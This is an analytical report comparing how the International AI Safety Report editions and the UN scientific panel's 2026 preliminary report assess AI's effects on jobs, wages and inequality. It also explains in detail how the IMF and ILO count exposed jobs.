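# Labour market and inequality effects in international assessments of AI risk

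## The assessments and the economic terms they use

International assessments of AI risk are reports, requested by governments, in which experts summarise research on what artificial intelligence can do and what harm it could cause. Since 2024 they have listed economic effects among the harms. Workers may lose jobs or pay to automation. Some countries may fall behind others in using, building and influencing AI (the "AI divide"), and a few companies may come to control the market ("market concentration"). The assessments also list the use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems.

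The main assessments are the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) and the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel report). The Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has an interim edition (2024) and two full editions (2025 and 2026). The UN panel report came out in July 2026. Both concentrate on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as chatbots, or agents that carry out multi-step work with little supervision.

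### How the documents came about

The Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the countries attending agreed to back a review of the science on the most advanced AI. The British government, as host, asked Bengio to chair it. The founding statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), set two limits that have applied ever since: the report would summarise existing research rather than produce new material, and it would make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

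Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition, appeared in May 2024, before a second summit in Seoul. Its 75 contributors included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), appeared in January 2025, before a summit in Paris. It had 96 contributors, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that gathers economic data and advises governments, also nominated a panel member. The UK government states that neither industry nor government influenced the content. However, companies did comment on drafts, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are listed as reviewers.

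Writing for the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had scored higher than every earlier model on several of the field's hardest tests. Bengio added a note telling readers that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended. Because of such delays, short papers called Key Updates come out between full editions. *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), from October 2025, justifies them on the grounds that significant changes can occur in the field within months and sometimes weeks. It includes a short passage on the labour market. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published a month later, covers technical safeguards and companies' risk management but not jobs.

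Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the current edition, which appeared in February 2026 before a summit in India. The writing team had more than 30 members, and over 100 experts contributed in some way. Outside specialists read early drafts. Companies, civil society organisations, a group of senior advisers and the advisory panel then read a consolidated draft, and the writers decided how to handle the comments. The OECD, the EU and the UN again nominated panel members. The United States had a nominee on the panel for the interim and 2025 editions but is not on the printed list for 2026. The writers considered evidence published before December 2025. They also narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This change kept the section on jobs but removed those on the AI divide and market concentration.

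Member states promised the UN panel in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and according to the United Nations the General Assembly established it by resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. IISD, an institute that follows UN negotiations, reports in *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* that the Secretary-General announced 40 names on 4 February 2026 and the Assembly appointed them for a three-year term from 12 February. The members first met in March and wrote the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in three months, with one meeting in person and more than 60 online. They serve in a personal capacity, and none of them has to endorse every point. In a press release of 1 July, the United Nations (2026) promised a full report in 2027. The panel has left wider consultation with outside experts for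 later, so the preliminary report has probably had less outside scrutiny than either full edition of the Safety Report.

The United Nations panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which is close to the Bletchley formula. But the panel effectively makes a recommendation when it writes that AI's economic effects will remain hard to measure unless countries update their statistical systems and developers give them more access. Bengio and colleagues are more careful. They list proposals, such as pacing the release of AI so that workers can adapt, without endorsing any of them.

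The two bodies also share people. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are members of the panel and senior advisers to the 2026 edition of the Safety Report. Hoda Heidari, another member, helped write the interim and 2025 editions. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's nominee to the Safety Report's panel for those two editions, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. Where the two assessments agree, they are therefore not independent readings of the evidence.

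### Who supplies the economics

Most of the people involved are computer scientists. The best-known economist is Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. He does not appear in the interim edition but has been a senior adviser to everything the Safety Report's team has published since. Two more economists with long records of research on automation, David Autor and Anton Korinek, were informal reviewers of the 2026 edition. These roles do not mean that the three economists endorse the text. Bengio and colleagues state that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, and informal reviewers are less closely involved than senior advisers.

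The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has published widely cited estimates of how many jobs AI could affect, and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of its research department was a senior adviser to the interim and 2025 editions. The 2026 edition lists neither him nor anyone else from the IMF. None of the documents names a contributor from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work and employment. The ILO's absence from the UN panel is odd, because the panel's rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN system, including the bodies for industrial development, telecommunications, human rights, and education and culture. The panel does cite IMF work on exposure in poorer economies and joint ILO and World Bank evidence on Latin America.

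The international organisations did not fill the gap through their nominations either. The nominees Bengio lists in the 2025 edition hold technology posts: the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, an official of the EU's AI Office, and the UN's technology envoy. Going by the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, one of the UN panel's 40 members is an economist, Leslie Teo. He now directs AI products at AI Singapore, where he leads work on a language model for Southeast Asia. He was previously chief economist of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. According to GIC's *Leslie Teo*, he has a doctorate in economics and finance and began his career at the IMF in 1996.

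Company staff, by contrast, are well represented on the UN panel, whose members include employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. Such companies comment on drafts of the Safety Report, but on the panel their employees are among the authors, although in a personal capacity. These affiliations matter more for the passages about market concentration than for those about jobs.

An assessment with little in-house expertise in economics can still summarise the research accurately, because its job is to report other people's work. But its economic passages are only as good as the fairly small set of outside studies they draw on, and they depend heavily on using a few terms precisely.

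### Exposure, substitution, complementarity and displacement

In a hypothetical translation agency, ten translators each work 40 hours a week. Each spends 24 hours drafting translations and 16 revising drafts, checking terms and talking to clients. A language model that can write a usable draft then becomes available.

Exposure is the degree to which AI could technically perform or assist with the tasks in a job. Here the model can do the drafting, so 24 of 40 hours, or 60% of the job, are exposed. That figure is the same even if the agency never buys the software. It also does not show whether the translators gain or lose, because Bengio and colleagues, like most researchers, count a task as exposed whether AI can do it or help a person do it.

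Substitution means that AI does workers' tasks in their place, while complementarity means that it makes their remaining tasks more valuable. If a translation agency buys software that does the drafting, a job that used to take a translator 40 hours might take 16, all spent revising, checking and talking to clients. She then delivers two and a half times as many pages per hour. If she revises contracts, where a wrong clause is expensive, each hour of her work may be worth a good deal more. The software therefore substitutes for part of her job and complements the rest.

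Displacement is the involuntary loss of a job, or of work, because of automation. Whether automation displaces workers depends on demand. The agency used to need 400 hours of labour a week. If orders stay the same, it now needs 160, so it keeps four translators and six lose their jobs. If cheaper translation brings in two and a half times as many orders, it needs 400 hours again and nobody loses their job. If orders triple, it needs 480 hours and hires two more translators. Exposure is 60% in all three cases. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that higher productivity can raise employment or wages when demand for the output grows at least as fast, and can lower them when it does not.

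Pay can also change while the number of jobs stays the same. If revising a machine's draft takes less training than translating from scratch, more people can do it, and the hourly rate may fall even if all ten translators keep their jobs. The glossary of the 2026 edition defines a broader term that includes such cases, "labour market disruption", which covers significant changes in the availability of jobs, the skills they require, the distribution of wages and the nature of work. A country could experience serious disruption in this sense without any change in its unemployment rate.

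The labour share is the fraction of national income paid to workers, with the rest going to owners of capital, such as shareholders and landlords. One automation scenario that the United Nations panel cites starts from a labour share of around 60%. The labour share can fall even while wages rise. For example, if AI raises a country's income from 100 to 150 and total wages from 60 to 75, workers as a group earn a quarter more, but their share drops from 60% to 50% because the owners' income rises from 40 to 75. Someone worried about poverty could see this as an improvement, while someone worried about inequality could see it as a setback.

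### Systemic risk and the evidence dilemma

The Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, sorts risks into three groups. Malicious use covers people who set out to do harm with AI, and malfunctions cover systems that fail to work as intended. The six translators who lose their jobs fit neither group, since nobody meant them harm and the software worked well. Their case falls under the third group, systemic risks, which the report defines as risks from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. According to its glossary, these risks come from changes in behaviour, organisations and social structures rather than directly from what AI can do.

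"Systemic risk" has other meanings elsewhere, and the one in the EU's AI Act is nearly the opposite. The Act uses the term for risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so the source of the danger is the model itself. A model could therefore carry systemic risk under the Act because it might help someone build a weapon, which the Safety Report would classify as malicious use. In the Safety Report, job losses from ordinary software that works as intended are a systemic risk, whichever model the firms use.

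Both bodies also rely on the idea of an "evidence dilemma", which arises because AI changes quickly while evidence about its effects arrives slowly. Bengio and colleagues describe two risks for policymakers: acting early on weak evidence could entrench ineffective or harmful measures, and waiting for strong evidence could leave society exposed in the meantime. The United Nations panel uses the same term, but its summary mentions only the second risk, that by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to decide. The summary therefore gives a reason to act quickly but omits the opposing risk that makes the choice a dilemma.

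Acting early on job losses can waste money. Suppose a government considers paying the translators to retrain. If it acts at once and orders then triple, it has spent money moving people out of a growing occupation. If it waits until the employment records are clear, some of the six may have been out of work for years. It is also uncertain whether retraining would help, since Bengio and colleagues note that studies of it show mixed results. They add that the harm and the benefit often stem from the same application of AI. A filter that stops a chatbot from helping with a bioweapon barely affects most users, whereas a rule that keeps the translation software out of the agency also keeps out the cheaper translations.

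How soon strong evidence arrives depends partly on what data are collected. Data on which occupations use AI are scarce, particularly outside the United States, and researchers find it hard to link the data they have to records of employment, wages and hiring. Most studies therefore use exposure as a stand-in for use. In the invented agency, such a study would record 60% exposure whether six translators had lost their jobs or the firm had hired two more.

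## What each assessment says about jobs and wages

All four assessments expect AI to change a large share of jobs, but none estimates how many people will lose theirs. They differ in how firmly they predict job losses and in how seriously they take the idea that AI could do nearly all work. They also differ on the main problem, as the UN panel seems less concerned with the number of jobs than with who gets the gains. Some changes between editions follow new research, while others look like rewording that no new finding explains.

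### How firmly they predict job losses

The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, published in May 2024, said that general-purpose AI was likely to transform a range of jobs and "could displace workers". The next edition, the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, described displacement as likely rather than just possible, although its magnitude and timing remained uncertain.

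Most of the new evidence between the two editions showed that people were taking up AI quickly and that it raised productivity in real workplaces. Little of it was about job loss, and the earlier edition had already cited the fall in demand for freelance writers after ChatGPT's release. The 2025 edition does include figures from firms that use AI, but they hardly support its firmer wording. Of these firms, 27% reported that AI had replaced some of their workers' tasks, but only 5% reported any change in employment, and more than half of those changes were increases. The prediction therefore rests on what AI can do and how fast it is spreading. That is a reasonable basis for a forecast, but a reader could easily mistake the forecast for a finding about jobs already lost.

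For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues changed the section's title from "Labour market risks" to "Labour market impacts" and wrote a milder headline. They write that experts expect AI to speed up job turnover and reshape the demand for labour. Turnover includes moves to new jobs as well as job losses. New evidence gives some grounds for the change. National studies from Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and total employment, although other studies found declining employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations.

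The section also shrank from nine pages to five. In 2025 Bengio explained why losing a job counts as a serious harm, citing the right to work in Article 23 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and research that links involuntary job loss to years of lower earnings, worse health and higher mortality. The 2026 edition omits both passages. It mainly keeps a remark that past periods of adjustment caused displaced workers significant hardship, and that many workers saw strong gains in real wages in the longer term. It does not suggest that later research had overturned the older findings. The cut probably has more to do with length and the narrower focus on emerging risks, but it removes most of the case for treating unemployment as a serious risk.

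The 2026 section also omits the earlier material on women and on workplace monitoring. The 2025 edition included an estimate that the share of jobs AI puts at risk is twice as large for women as for men, and a review of ten studies in which women were about 25% less likely to use generative AI. It also described employers who use AI to assign tasks and track productivity, often without testing the effects on their staff, and studies in which such monitoring harmed workers' wellbeing. An assessment that covers only employment and wages will miss that harm, because workers can suffer it without losing their jobs or any pay.

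### Which tasks AI takes over

Besides the national studies, the 2026 edition mostly adds data on adoption. Bengio and colleagues report that 46% of American workers used general-purpose AI by the middle of 2025, up from 30% the previous December. More than half of working-age people use AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, compared with under 10% in many lower-income economies.

A new result on wages also shows that pay and employment can move in opposite directions. Suppose the translators in the hypothetical agency spend part of the week on routine letters and part on patents, which take years to learn to translate well. If software takes over the patents, the job requires less skill and more people can do it, so employment in the occupation tends to grow while pay falls. If software takes over the letters, only the difficult work is left, so pay tends to rise but there are fewer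 jobs. Bengio and colleagues report that recent research confirms both patterns. Workers in an occupation may therefore be worse off even when a study finds stable employment. The same is true when a study finds rising pay, since it may cover only those who kept their jobs.

Earlier editions treated wages more broadly. The interim edition called the expected effect ambiguous. It said AI could raise pay by making workers more productive, growing the economy, creating new tasks and speeding up research. Pay could fall if automation reduces the demand for labour faster than new tasks appear. Wages could also rise at first and then fall as more people compete for the remaining work. If so, rising wages in the first years of adoption would be weak evidence of where wages end up.

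### How seriously they take mass automation

The most extreme possibility in these documents is that AI comes to do virtually all knowledge work more cheaply than people can. In 2024 there was little economic research on this. Models of it suggested that wages could collapse across many sectors and that far fewer people would work, although some demand for human labour might survive because customers prefer dealing with people or society wants people to stay in control. Bengio added that economists considered such scenarios "relatively fringe".

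In the 2025 edition, Bengio called similar claims "controversial" rather than "fringe". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues attach no label and write only that other economists argue for this view. Bengio cited no source for either label, so it is hard to tell whether economists' opinions have changed or only the wording. The United Nations panel lists a full-automation model, in which real wages fall sharply, among its macroeconomic forecasts, without saying how many economists find it plausible.

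The mass automation that the models assume has become more plausible, at least for some kinds of work. In the 2025 edition, Bengio singled out AI agents as a reason to expect faster disruption, because an agent can chain tasks together and automate a whole workflow. Faster disruption would also leave governments less time to respond. In July 2026, the United Nations panel cited a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. That finding is about software, whereas the models require similar progress in nearly every occupation.

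The two 2026 documents explain disagreement among experts differently. Bengio and colleagues trace many of the disagreements to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable tasks more cheaply than humans. If they are right, watching AI improve should settle much of the argument. The United Nations panel cites a large forecasting exercise in which most of the disagreement remained even when experts considered the same scenario for AI progress. The panel concludes that the experts disagreed about how labour markets absorb AI. Both explanations may be correct, since the exercise's headline forecasts are for 2030 and the argument about mass automation has no date. But if the panel is right, better forecasts of what AI can do would not much narrow predictions about jobs over the next few years.

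### The UN panel's emphasis on job quality and distribution

The United Nations panel prefers to frame labour effects around tasks, new work and job quality "rather than simple displacement". In the translation agency, a displacement count would give the number of translators who lost their jobs. The panel would also ask which tasks the software now did, what new kinds of work had appeared, and whether the remaining jobs had become better or worse. It defines a good job as one with fair compensation, worker autonomy and "a reliable path to social dignity".

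This frame covers more of what workers care about, including monitoring, which the Safety Report no longer covers. But the panel's economic section contains little about how people move from lost jobs to new ones, and new work in one place does not compensate a translator who lost her job in another. The interim edition of the Safety Report addressed this problem directly. Displaced workers may need time to retrain, may be unable to move to where the vacancies are, and may lack the skills for the new jobs. Unemployment can then rise even if total demand for labour stays the same. The losses also tend to fall on a few people, while the gains are spread thinly across the economy.

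The United Nations panel treats who captures the economic gains as the core unresolved question. The earlier assessments had described opposing effects on inequality. Less experienced workers often gain the most productivity within an occupation, which could narrow pay gaps, but AI could help high earners most across occupations. Bengio also cited an estimate that 50–70% of the growth in US wage inequality over four decades came from the falling relative pay of people who did routine tasks in industries that automated heavily. Labour's share of global income fell by about six percentage points between 1980 and 2022, and a tenth of earners typically receive most capital income. Further automation could therefore widen inequality even if pay gaps among workers narrowed.

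The panel makes two points that the Safety Report's labour sections lack. First, a government that relies on taxing wages could lose revenue if income shifts to owners of capital. Second, the panel suggests that AI "may invert the politics of automation", because the exposed occupations are unusually concentrated among skilled and well-paid workers. Presumably lawyers and programmers would then ask for protection, as factory workers did before. The panel offers no evidence about how such groups would vote or lobby, so this suggestion is better read as a hypothesis.

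Some of the UN's other statements are firmer than the panel's findings. In the United Nations press release, Amandeep Singh Gill says that AI can displace workers and widen inequality where institutions, skills and data are lacking, and he calls these realities "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". In its list of evidence gaps, however, the panel states that current research allows no clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects.

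### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

The United Nations panel warns about "AI washing", its term for false, misleading or exaggerated claims about what AI can do. It considers the problem particularly acute in the current wave of layoffs that companies publicly attribute to AI. Investors may react better to news that AI has replaced 500 employees than to news that sales have fallen, so a company cutting staff for ordinary reasons has a motive to cite AI as the cause.

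The panel does not estimate how many layoffs companies have wrongly blamed on AI. Its two references are an article in *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the public, and a news item from the Society for Human Resource Management, an association of personnel managers. These sources justify caution when companies attribute layoffs to AI, but they do not show that most of those layoffs had other causes.

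Layoff announcements can also miss real effects of AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring after the release of ChatGPT, particularly for junior positions. A firm that stops recruiting graduates has no layoffs to announce. A count of "AI layoffs" in the news could therefore include job cuts wrongly attributed to AI and omit jobs that firms never filled because of it.

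The panel is not entirely consistent in its caution about company statements. Directly after the warning, it writes that worldwide adoption has scaled rapidly, citing a statement OpenAI issued with a $110 billion funding round. The user count is the company's own figure, published while it was raising money, though such a count is easier to check than a claim that AI replaced a department, and other evidence also points to fast adoption.

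### The claim that most jobs are new

The most reassuring figure in the United Nations panel's discussion of work is in the section on economics, which states that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary states instead that over 60% of jobs in 2018 are new compared to 1945, and it names no country. Bengio had used the figure earlier, in the interim edition, also without naming the United States, but had described it more accurately as the share of employment in jobs with titles that did not exist in 1940.

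The number comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), a study of American census records. The Census Bureau keeps an index of roughly 35,000 job titles, which its staff use to classify people's answers on census forms. *New Frontiers* compared successive editions of the index from 1940 to 2018 and picked out the titles that seemed to describe new work, ignoring rewordings. For example, it did not count "Software applications developer" because "Software developer" was already there. The index comes out about once a decade and the comparison starts in 1940, so the year 1945 is a mistake.

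A new title does not always mean a new job. "Mental-health counselor" entered the index in 1970 and "Sommelier" in 2010. People had done both jobs before, but too few for the Bureau to list the titles separately. Other titles describe a new specialty within an old trade, such as an electrician who installs solar panels. The claim that jobs with new titles "did not exist in 1940" is therefore too strong, even for the United States.

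The share of employment is also an estimate, because the Census Bureau does not record how many people hold each detailed title. Autor and colleagues, who call the employment figures approximate, assumed that workers are spread evenly across the titles in each occupation. If 60 of the 100 titles in an occupation are new and the occupation employs a million people, they count 600,000 people in new work. When they checked this method against detailed records from 1940, occupations with more new titles did have more workers in them, but the increase was less than one for one. The method may therefore exaggerate the differences between occupations, such as the gap between professionals, with 74% in new work, and production workers, with 46%.

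Even a perfectly measured 60% would not show how many jobs the economy had gained. Suppose a country had 100 million jobs in 1940:

| Jobs in 2018 | Under new titles | Under old titles | Net change since 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 150 million | 100 million | +150 million |
| 100 million | 60 million | 40 million | 0 |
| 50 million | 30 million | 20 million | −50 million |

The share of new work is 60% in every row, so it is not evidence that employment grew. American employment did grow a great deal over the period, but the evidence for that is the total number of jobs. The index also cannot measure how much work disappeared, because the Bureau does not systematically delete extinct titles, and Autor and colleagues warn against using it for this purpose.

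The study's evidence on whether new work makes up for automation is less comforting. Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents issued since 1920 with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers do (such as a mail-processing machine, for mail handlers), and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces (such as a method for strengthening fingernails, for nail technicians). Employment and total wages grew in occupations with more augmentation and shrank in those with more automation. To test whether the inventions caused these changes, the researchers used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict the later patents. They found that augmentation created new work and raised employment, while automation reduced employment without creating new work.

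The damage from automation seems to have grown since 1980, while the benefit from augmentation has not, although the authors caution that their measures are too rough for a definite conclusion. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. For people without a college education, low-paid jobs in personal and health services largely replaced the middle-paid ones. This history shows that an economy can keep creating new kinds of work for decades, but it doesn't guarantee that there will be enough of it or that people who lose their jobs will get the better new ones.

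The United Nations panel writes in its list of evidence gaps that new work is not automatically broad-based or high quality. Its executive summary, which more people will read, uses an estimate by Autor and colleagues to support the claim that technology can create new jobs if countries invest in skills, infrastructure and labour-market institutions. Autor and colleagues tested the effects of inventions and changes in demand, not of such investments. The summary also doesn't mention that the estimate is for the United States, which makes it look global, even though the panel warns elsewhere that evidence from rich economies may not apply where two thirds of the world's workers live.

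### Gaps and proposed responses

Both full editions of the Safety Report note how little is known about the new jobs that AI is creating. The 2025 edition says the data were insufficient to guide retraining programmes, and the 2026 edition says researchers had studied automation and displacement far more than new work or changing career paths. The United Nations panel sees a similar bias in the productivity research, which measures savings on existing tasks better than new goods and services. If AI were already creating a lot of new work, current studies could well miss it, so the lack of evidence does not show whether displaced workers will find other jobs.

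Each edition of the Safety Report discusses more policy responses than the last. The interim edition's labour section mentions little beyond support for workers in transition. The 2025 edition adds flexible policies, close monitoring of adoption and wages, and international coordination. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues also list technical proposals, such as slowing deployment and favouring AI that complements workers. But they say it is often hard to predict whether a given system will displace workers or complement them, which makes it difficult for governments to steer developers towards complementary systems. The UN panel puts more emphasis on investment in skills, although both full editions of the Safety Report found the evidence for retraining limited or mixed.

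| Document | Headline on jobs | Mass automation | Main gaps admitted | Responses discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, interim edition (2024) | Likely to transform jobs, could displace workers; wage effect ambiguous | "Relatively fringe" among economists | Pace of AI progress and adoption; few precise forecasts | Support for workers in transition |
| Bengio, 2025 edition | Likely to transform jobs and displace workers; size and timing uncertain | "Controversial" | Long-term effects; adoption outside the US; which policies protect workers | Flexible policy, monitoring, international coordination |
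| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 edition | Faster job turnover; early employment evidence mixed | A view that some economists hold | Actual AI use by occupation; new jobs; worker protection | Pacing deployment, complementary AI, better data |
| United Nations panel (July 2026) | No clear conclusion on labour effects; distribution is the core question | One model among widely differing forecasts | Evidence from poorer countries; whether gains on tasks add up | Investment in skills and institutions, updated statistics |

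## Exposure studies: how the ILO and IMF count affected jobs

The Safety Report begins its evidence on jobs with an IMF count that puts almost 40% of jobs worldwide, and 60% of those in advanced economies, in occupations with high exposure to AI. The ILO's count is lower, with about one worker in four in an exposed occupation and only 3.3% in occupations where AI could do most of the tasks.

For both the ILO and IMF totals, researchers compared what AI can do with a description of each occupation, scored the occupation, chose a cut-off and added up the people employed in occupations that scored above it. A country's total therefore depends on the researchers' scoring and choice of cut-off as well as on its mix of occupations. Neither total is based on observed changes in jobs.

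### How the IMF measures exposure

Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) calculated the IMF's figures in *Gen-AI*. Five of the eight researchers had developed the method three months earlier in *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023). The method starts from an index that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They listed ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, and 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and inductive reasoning. They used crowd-sourced ratings of how closely each application relates to each ability. Oral comprehension, for example, scored 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. An ability's overlap with AI is the sum of its ten ratings.

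An occupation's exposure is the average overlap of the abilities it needs:

AIOE = Σ(A × L × I) ÷ Σ(L × I)

An occupation's AI occupational exposure (AIOE) score is the average overlap between AI and 52 human abilities, weighted by how common and how important each ability is in that occupation. The weights come from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. If a job needs only reading (overlap 6, combined weight 20) and manual dexterity (overlap 2, combined weight 5), its exposure is (120 + 10) ÷ 25, or 5.2. With the weights swapped, its exposure falls to 2.8. Researchers usually rescale the results to run from 0 to 1.

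This index treats AI that replaces a worker and AI that helps one in the same way. Pizzinelli and colleagues therefore added a second score, θ (theta), for how likely AI is to complement the people in an occupation. From the 57 "work contexts" that O*NET records they picked 11, and they added a measure of how much education and training the job requires. They sorted these into six components:

- communication, such as speaking in public;
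- responsibility for outcomes and for other people's health;
- physical conditions, such as working outdoors;
- criticality, which includes how serious a mistake would be;
- routine, which scores higher when the work is less automated and less structured;
- skills, meaning the education and training required.

θ is the plain average of the six, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest value is 0.31, for people who cut and trim materials by hand, and the highest is 0.78, for oral surgeons. The median is 0.58. The adjusted exposure score is then:

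C-AIOE = AIOE × (1 − (θ − θmin))

Here θmin is the lowest value, 0.31. An occupation with an exposure score of 0.80 would keep that score if its θ were 0.31. At the median θ its score would fall to 0.58, and at the highest θ to 0.42. The adjustment can therefore remove at most 47% of an occupation's exposure.

For the headline figures, Cazzaniga and colleagues labelled an occupation's exposure "high" if it was above the median across occupations, and did the same for complementarity. They applied these labels, rather than the adjusted score, to employment data from 142 countries.

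| Country group | Jobs with high exposure | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60% | 27% | 33% |
| Emerging markets | 40% | 16% | 24% |
| Low-income countries | 26% | 8% | 18% |

Countries in the same income group can differ widely from the group's average. Among low-income countries, the share of jobs with high exposure ranges from about 4% to 46%, and among advanced economies from about 46% to 78%. Most of the variation comes from the kinds of work people do. Almost 70% of British jobs have high exposure, because many people there have office or professional jobs. In India, where farming employs a large part of the workforce, the figure is 26%.

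The measure is relative because the cut-off is a median. Take four occupations with exposure scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The median is 0.5, so the top two have "high" exposure, and if 60% of a country's workers are in those two, its exposure is 60%. Suppose AI improves and every score rises by 0.1. The median rises to 0.6, the same two occupations are above it, and the country's exposure is still 60%. The IMF's percentages therefore measure how much of a country's employment is in the more exposed half of occupations, not how much of it AI could affect in absolute terms or whether that amount is growing.

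Pizzinelli and colleagues wrote that the underlying index is "not apt to provide a headline figure" for the number of exposed workers, and that it would be unwise to attempt one while AI was changing so quickly. Three months later, all five co-wrote a note with others whose summary says that almost 40% of global employment is exposed to AI. The note mentions later that its indicators and thresholds are relative, but most people quote the summary.

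### How the ILO measures exposure

The ILO scores tasks instead of abilities. For *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) worked with NASK, a Polish state research institute, because Poland keeps an unusually detailed and up-to-date official list of occupations. The list covers about 2,500 occupations and 29,753 tasks.

The researchers first had three language models score every task from 0 (generative AI cannot automate it) to 1 (AI could do it with no human involved). The models' scores differed too much for the researchers to know which to follow, so they surveyed 1,640 people working in Poland about a representative sample of 2,861 tasks. Each person rated 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group, such as professionals or machine operators. After unusable answers were removed, 52,558 ratings remained.

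A group of experts from the ILO, NASK and the Polish labour ministry then reviewed 608 of these tasks. The researchers chose people who knew about work rather than AI, because they thought technologists tend to overstate what technology can do in real workplaces. The experts made some large changes. They cut the score for welding from the workers' average of 0.43 to 0.05, because generative AI cannot hold a torch, and raised the score for estimating a household budget from 0.37 to 0.64.

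Where the workers' and experts' scores differed, two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, each proposed a final score based on both, and the researchers averaged the two proposals. The models then scored the rest of the sample by comparison with similar tasks. A model used the whole sample as a reference to score the 3,265 tasks in the international classification of occupations, which can be matched to most countries' employment data. The researchers checked 364 tasks by hand because their scores had changed a lot since the ILO's first index in 2023.

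Each occupation ends up with two numbers. One is the mean score of its tasks. The other is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around that mean. Together they decide whether an occupation falls into one of four "gradients" of exposure:

| Gradient | Mean task score | Second condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (highest) | 0.6 or more | Mean minus standard deviation is at least 0.5 | Data entry clerks, payroll clerks, financial analysts |
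| 3 | 0.5 to just under 0.6 | None needed | Translators, bank tellers, applications programmers |
| 2 | 0.4 to just under 0.5 | Mean plus standard deviation is at least 0.5 | Graphic designers, shopkeepers |
| 1 | Under 0.4 | Mean plus standard deviation is at least 0.5 | Psychologists, cashiers, taxi drivers |

Worldwide, 24% of workers are in one of the four exposure gradients. The share is 11% in low-income countries and 34% in high-income countries. The top gradient includes 3.3% of workers worldwide, and eight of its 13 occupations are clerical.

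The lowest exposure gradient, gradient 1, includes taxi and van drivers, market traders, shop assistants and package deliverers. Taxi and van drivers have a mean score of only 0.28, but their tasks vary so much that the standard deviation is 0.23. The two add up to 0.51, so these drivers count as exposed. Lawyers have a higher mean, 0.36, but a standard deviation of 0.09, for a total of 0.45, so they do not count as exposed. The estimate that one worker in four is exposed therefore includes many people whose jobs contain only a few tasks that AI could take over.

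The 2023 index relied on a single language model, GPT-4, and divided affected jobs into three categories: automation (2.3% of world employment), augmentation (13%) and "the big unknown" (16.2%). Between 2023 and 2025 the total share of affected jobs fell from 31.5% to 24%, but the share in the top category rose from 2.3% to 3.3%. Gmyrek and colleagues lowered the scores of many clerical tasks, such as taking meeting notes, because two years of use had shown that these tasks needed more human effort than first assumed. They raised the scores of web developers, database specialists and people in finance because models could now handle images, audio and video and had begun to carry out multi-step tasks. The spread of scores within occupations also narrowed, which can move an occupation into the top category even if its mean score has fallen.

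### Why the totals differ

The two methods can classify the same job very differently, as they do with judges. Cazzaniga and colleagues class judges as highly exposed, because AI has become good at analysing text, but also as highly complementary, because society is unlikely to let software hand down rulings unsupervised. In the ILO's index, judges' tasks have a mean score of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Their sum, 0.39, is too low for any of the gradients or for the "minimal exposure" category below them, so the ILO classes judges as "not exposed".

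If the judge and an office clerk both have an IMF exposure score of 0.80, and θ is 0.70 for the judge and 0.45 for the clerk, their adjusted scores are 0.49 and 0.69, so the clerk is at greater risk of replacement. (These values of exposure and θ are invented, but they fall on the sides of the medians where the IMF puts the two jobs.) Both still count equally as exposed workers in the IMF's 40% headline figure. The ILO gives general office clerks a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, which just puts them in the top gradient. Both organisations therefore count the clerk as exposed, but they disagree about whether to count the judge.

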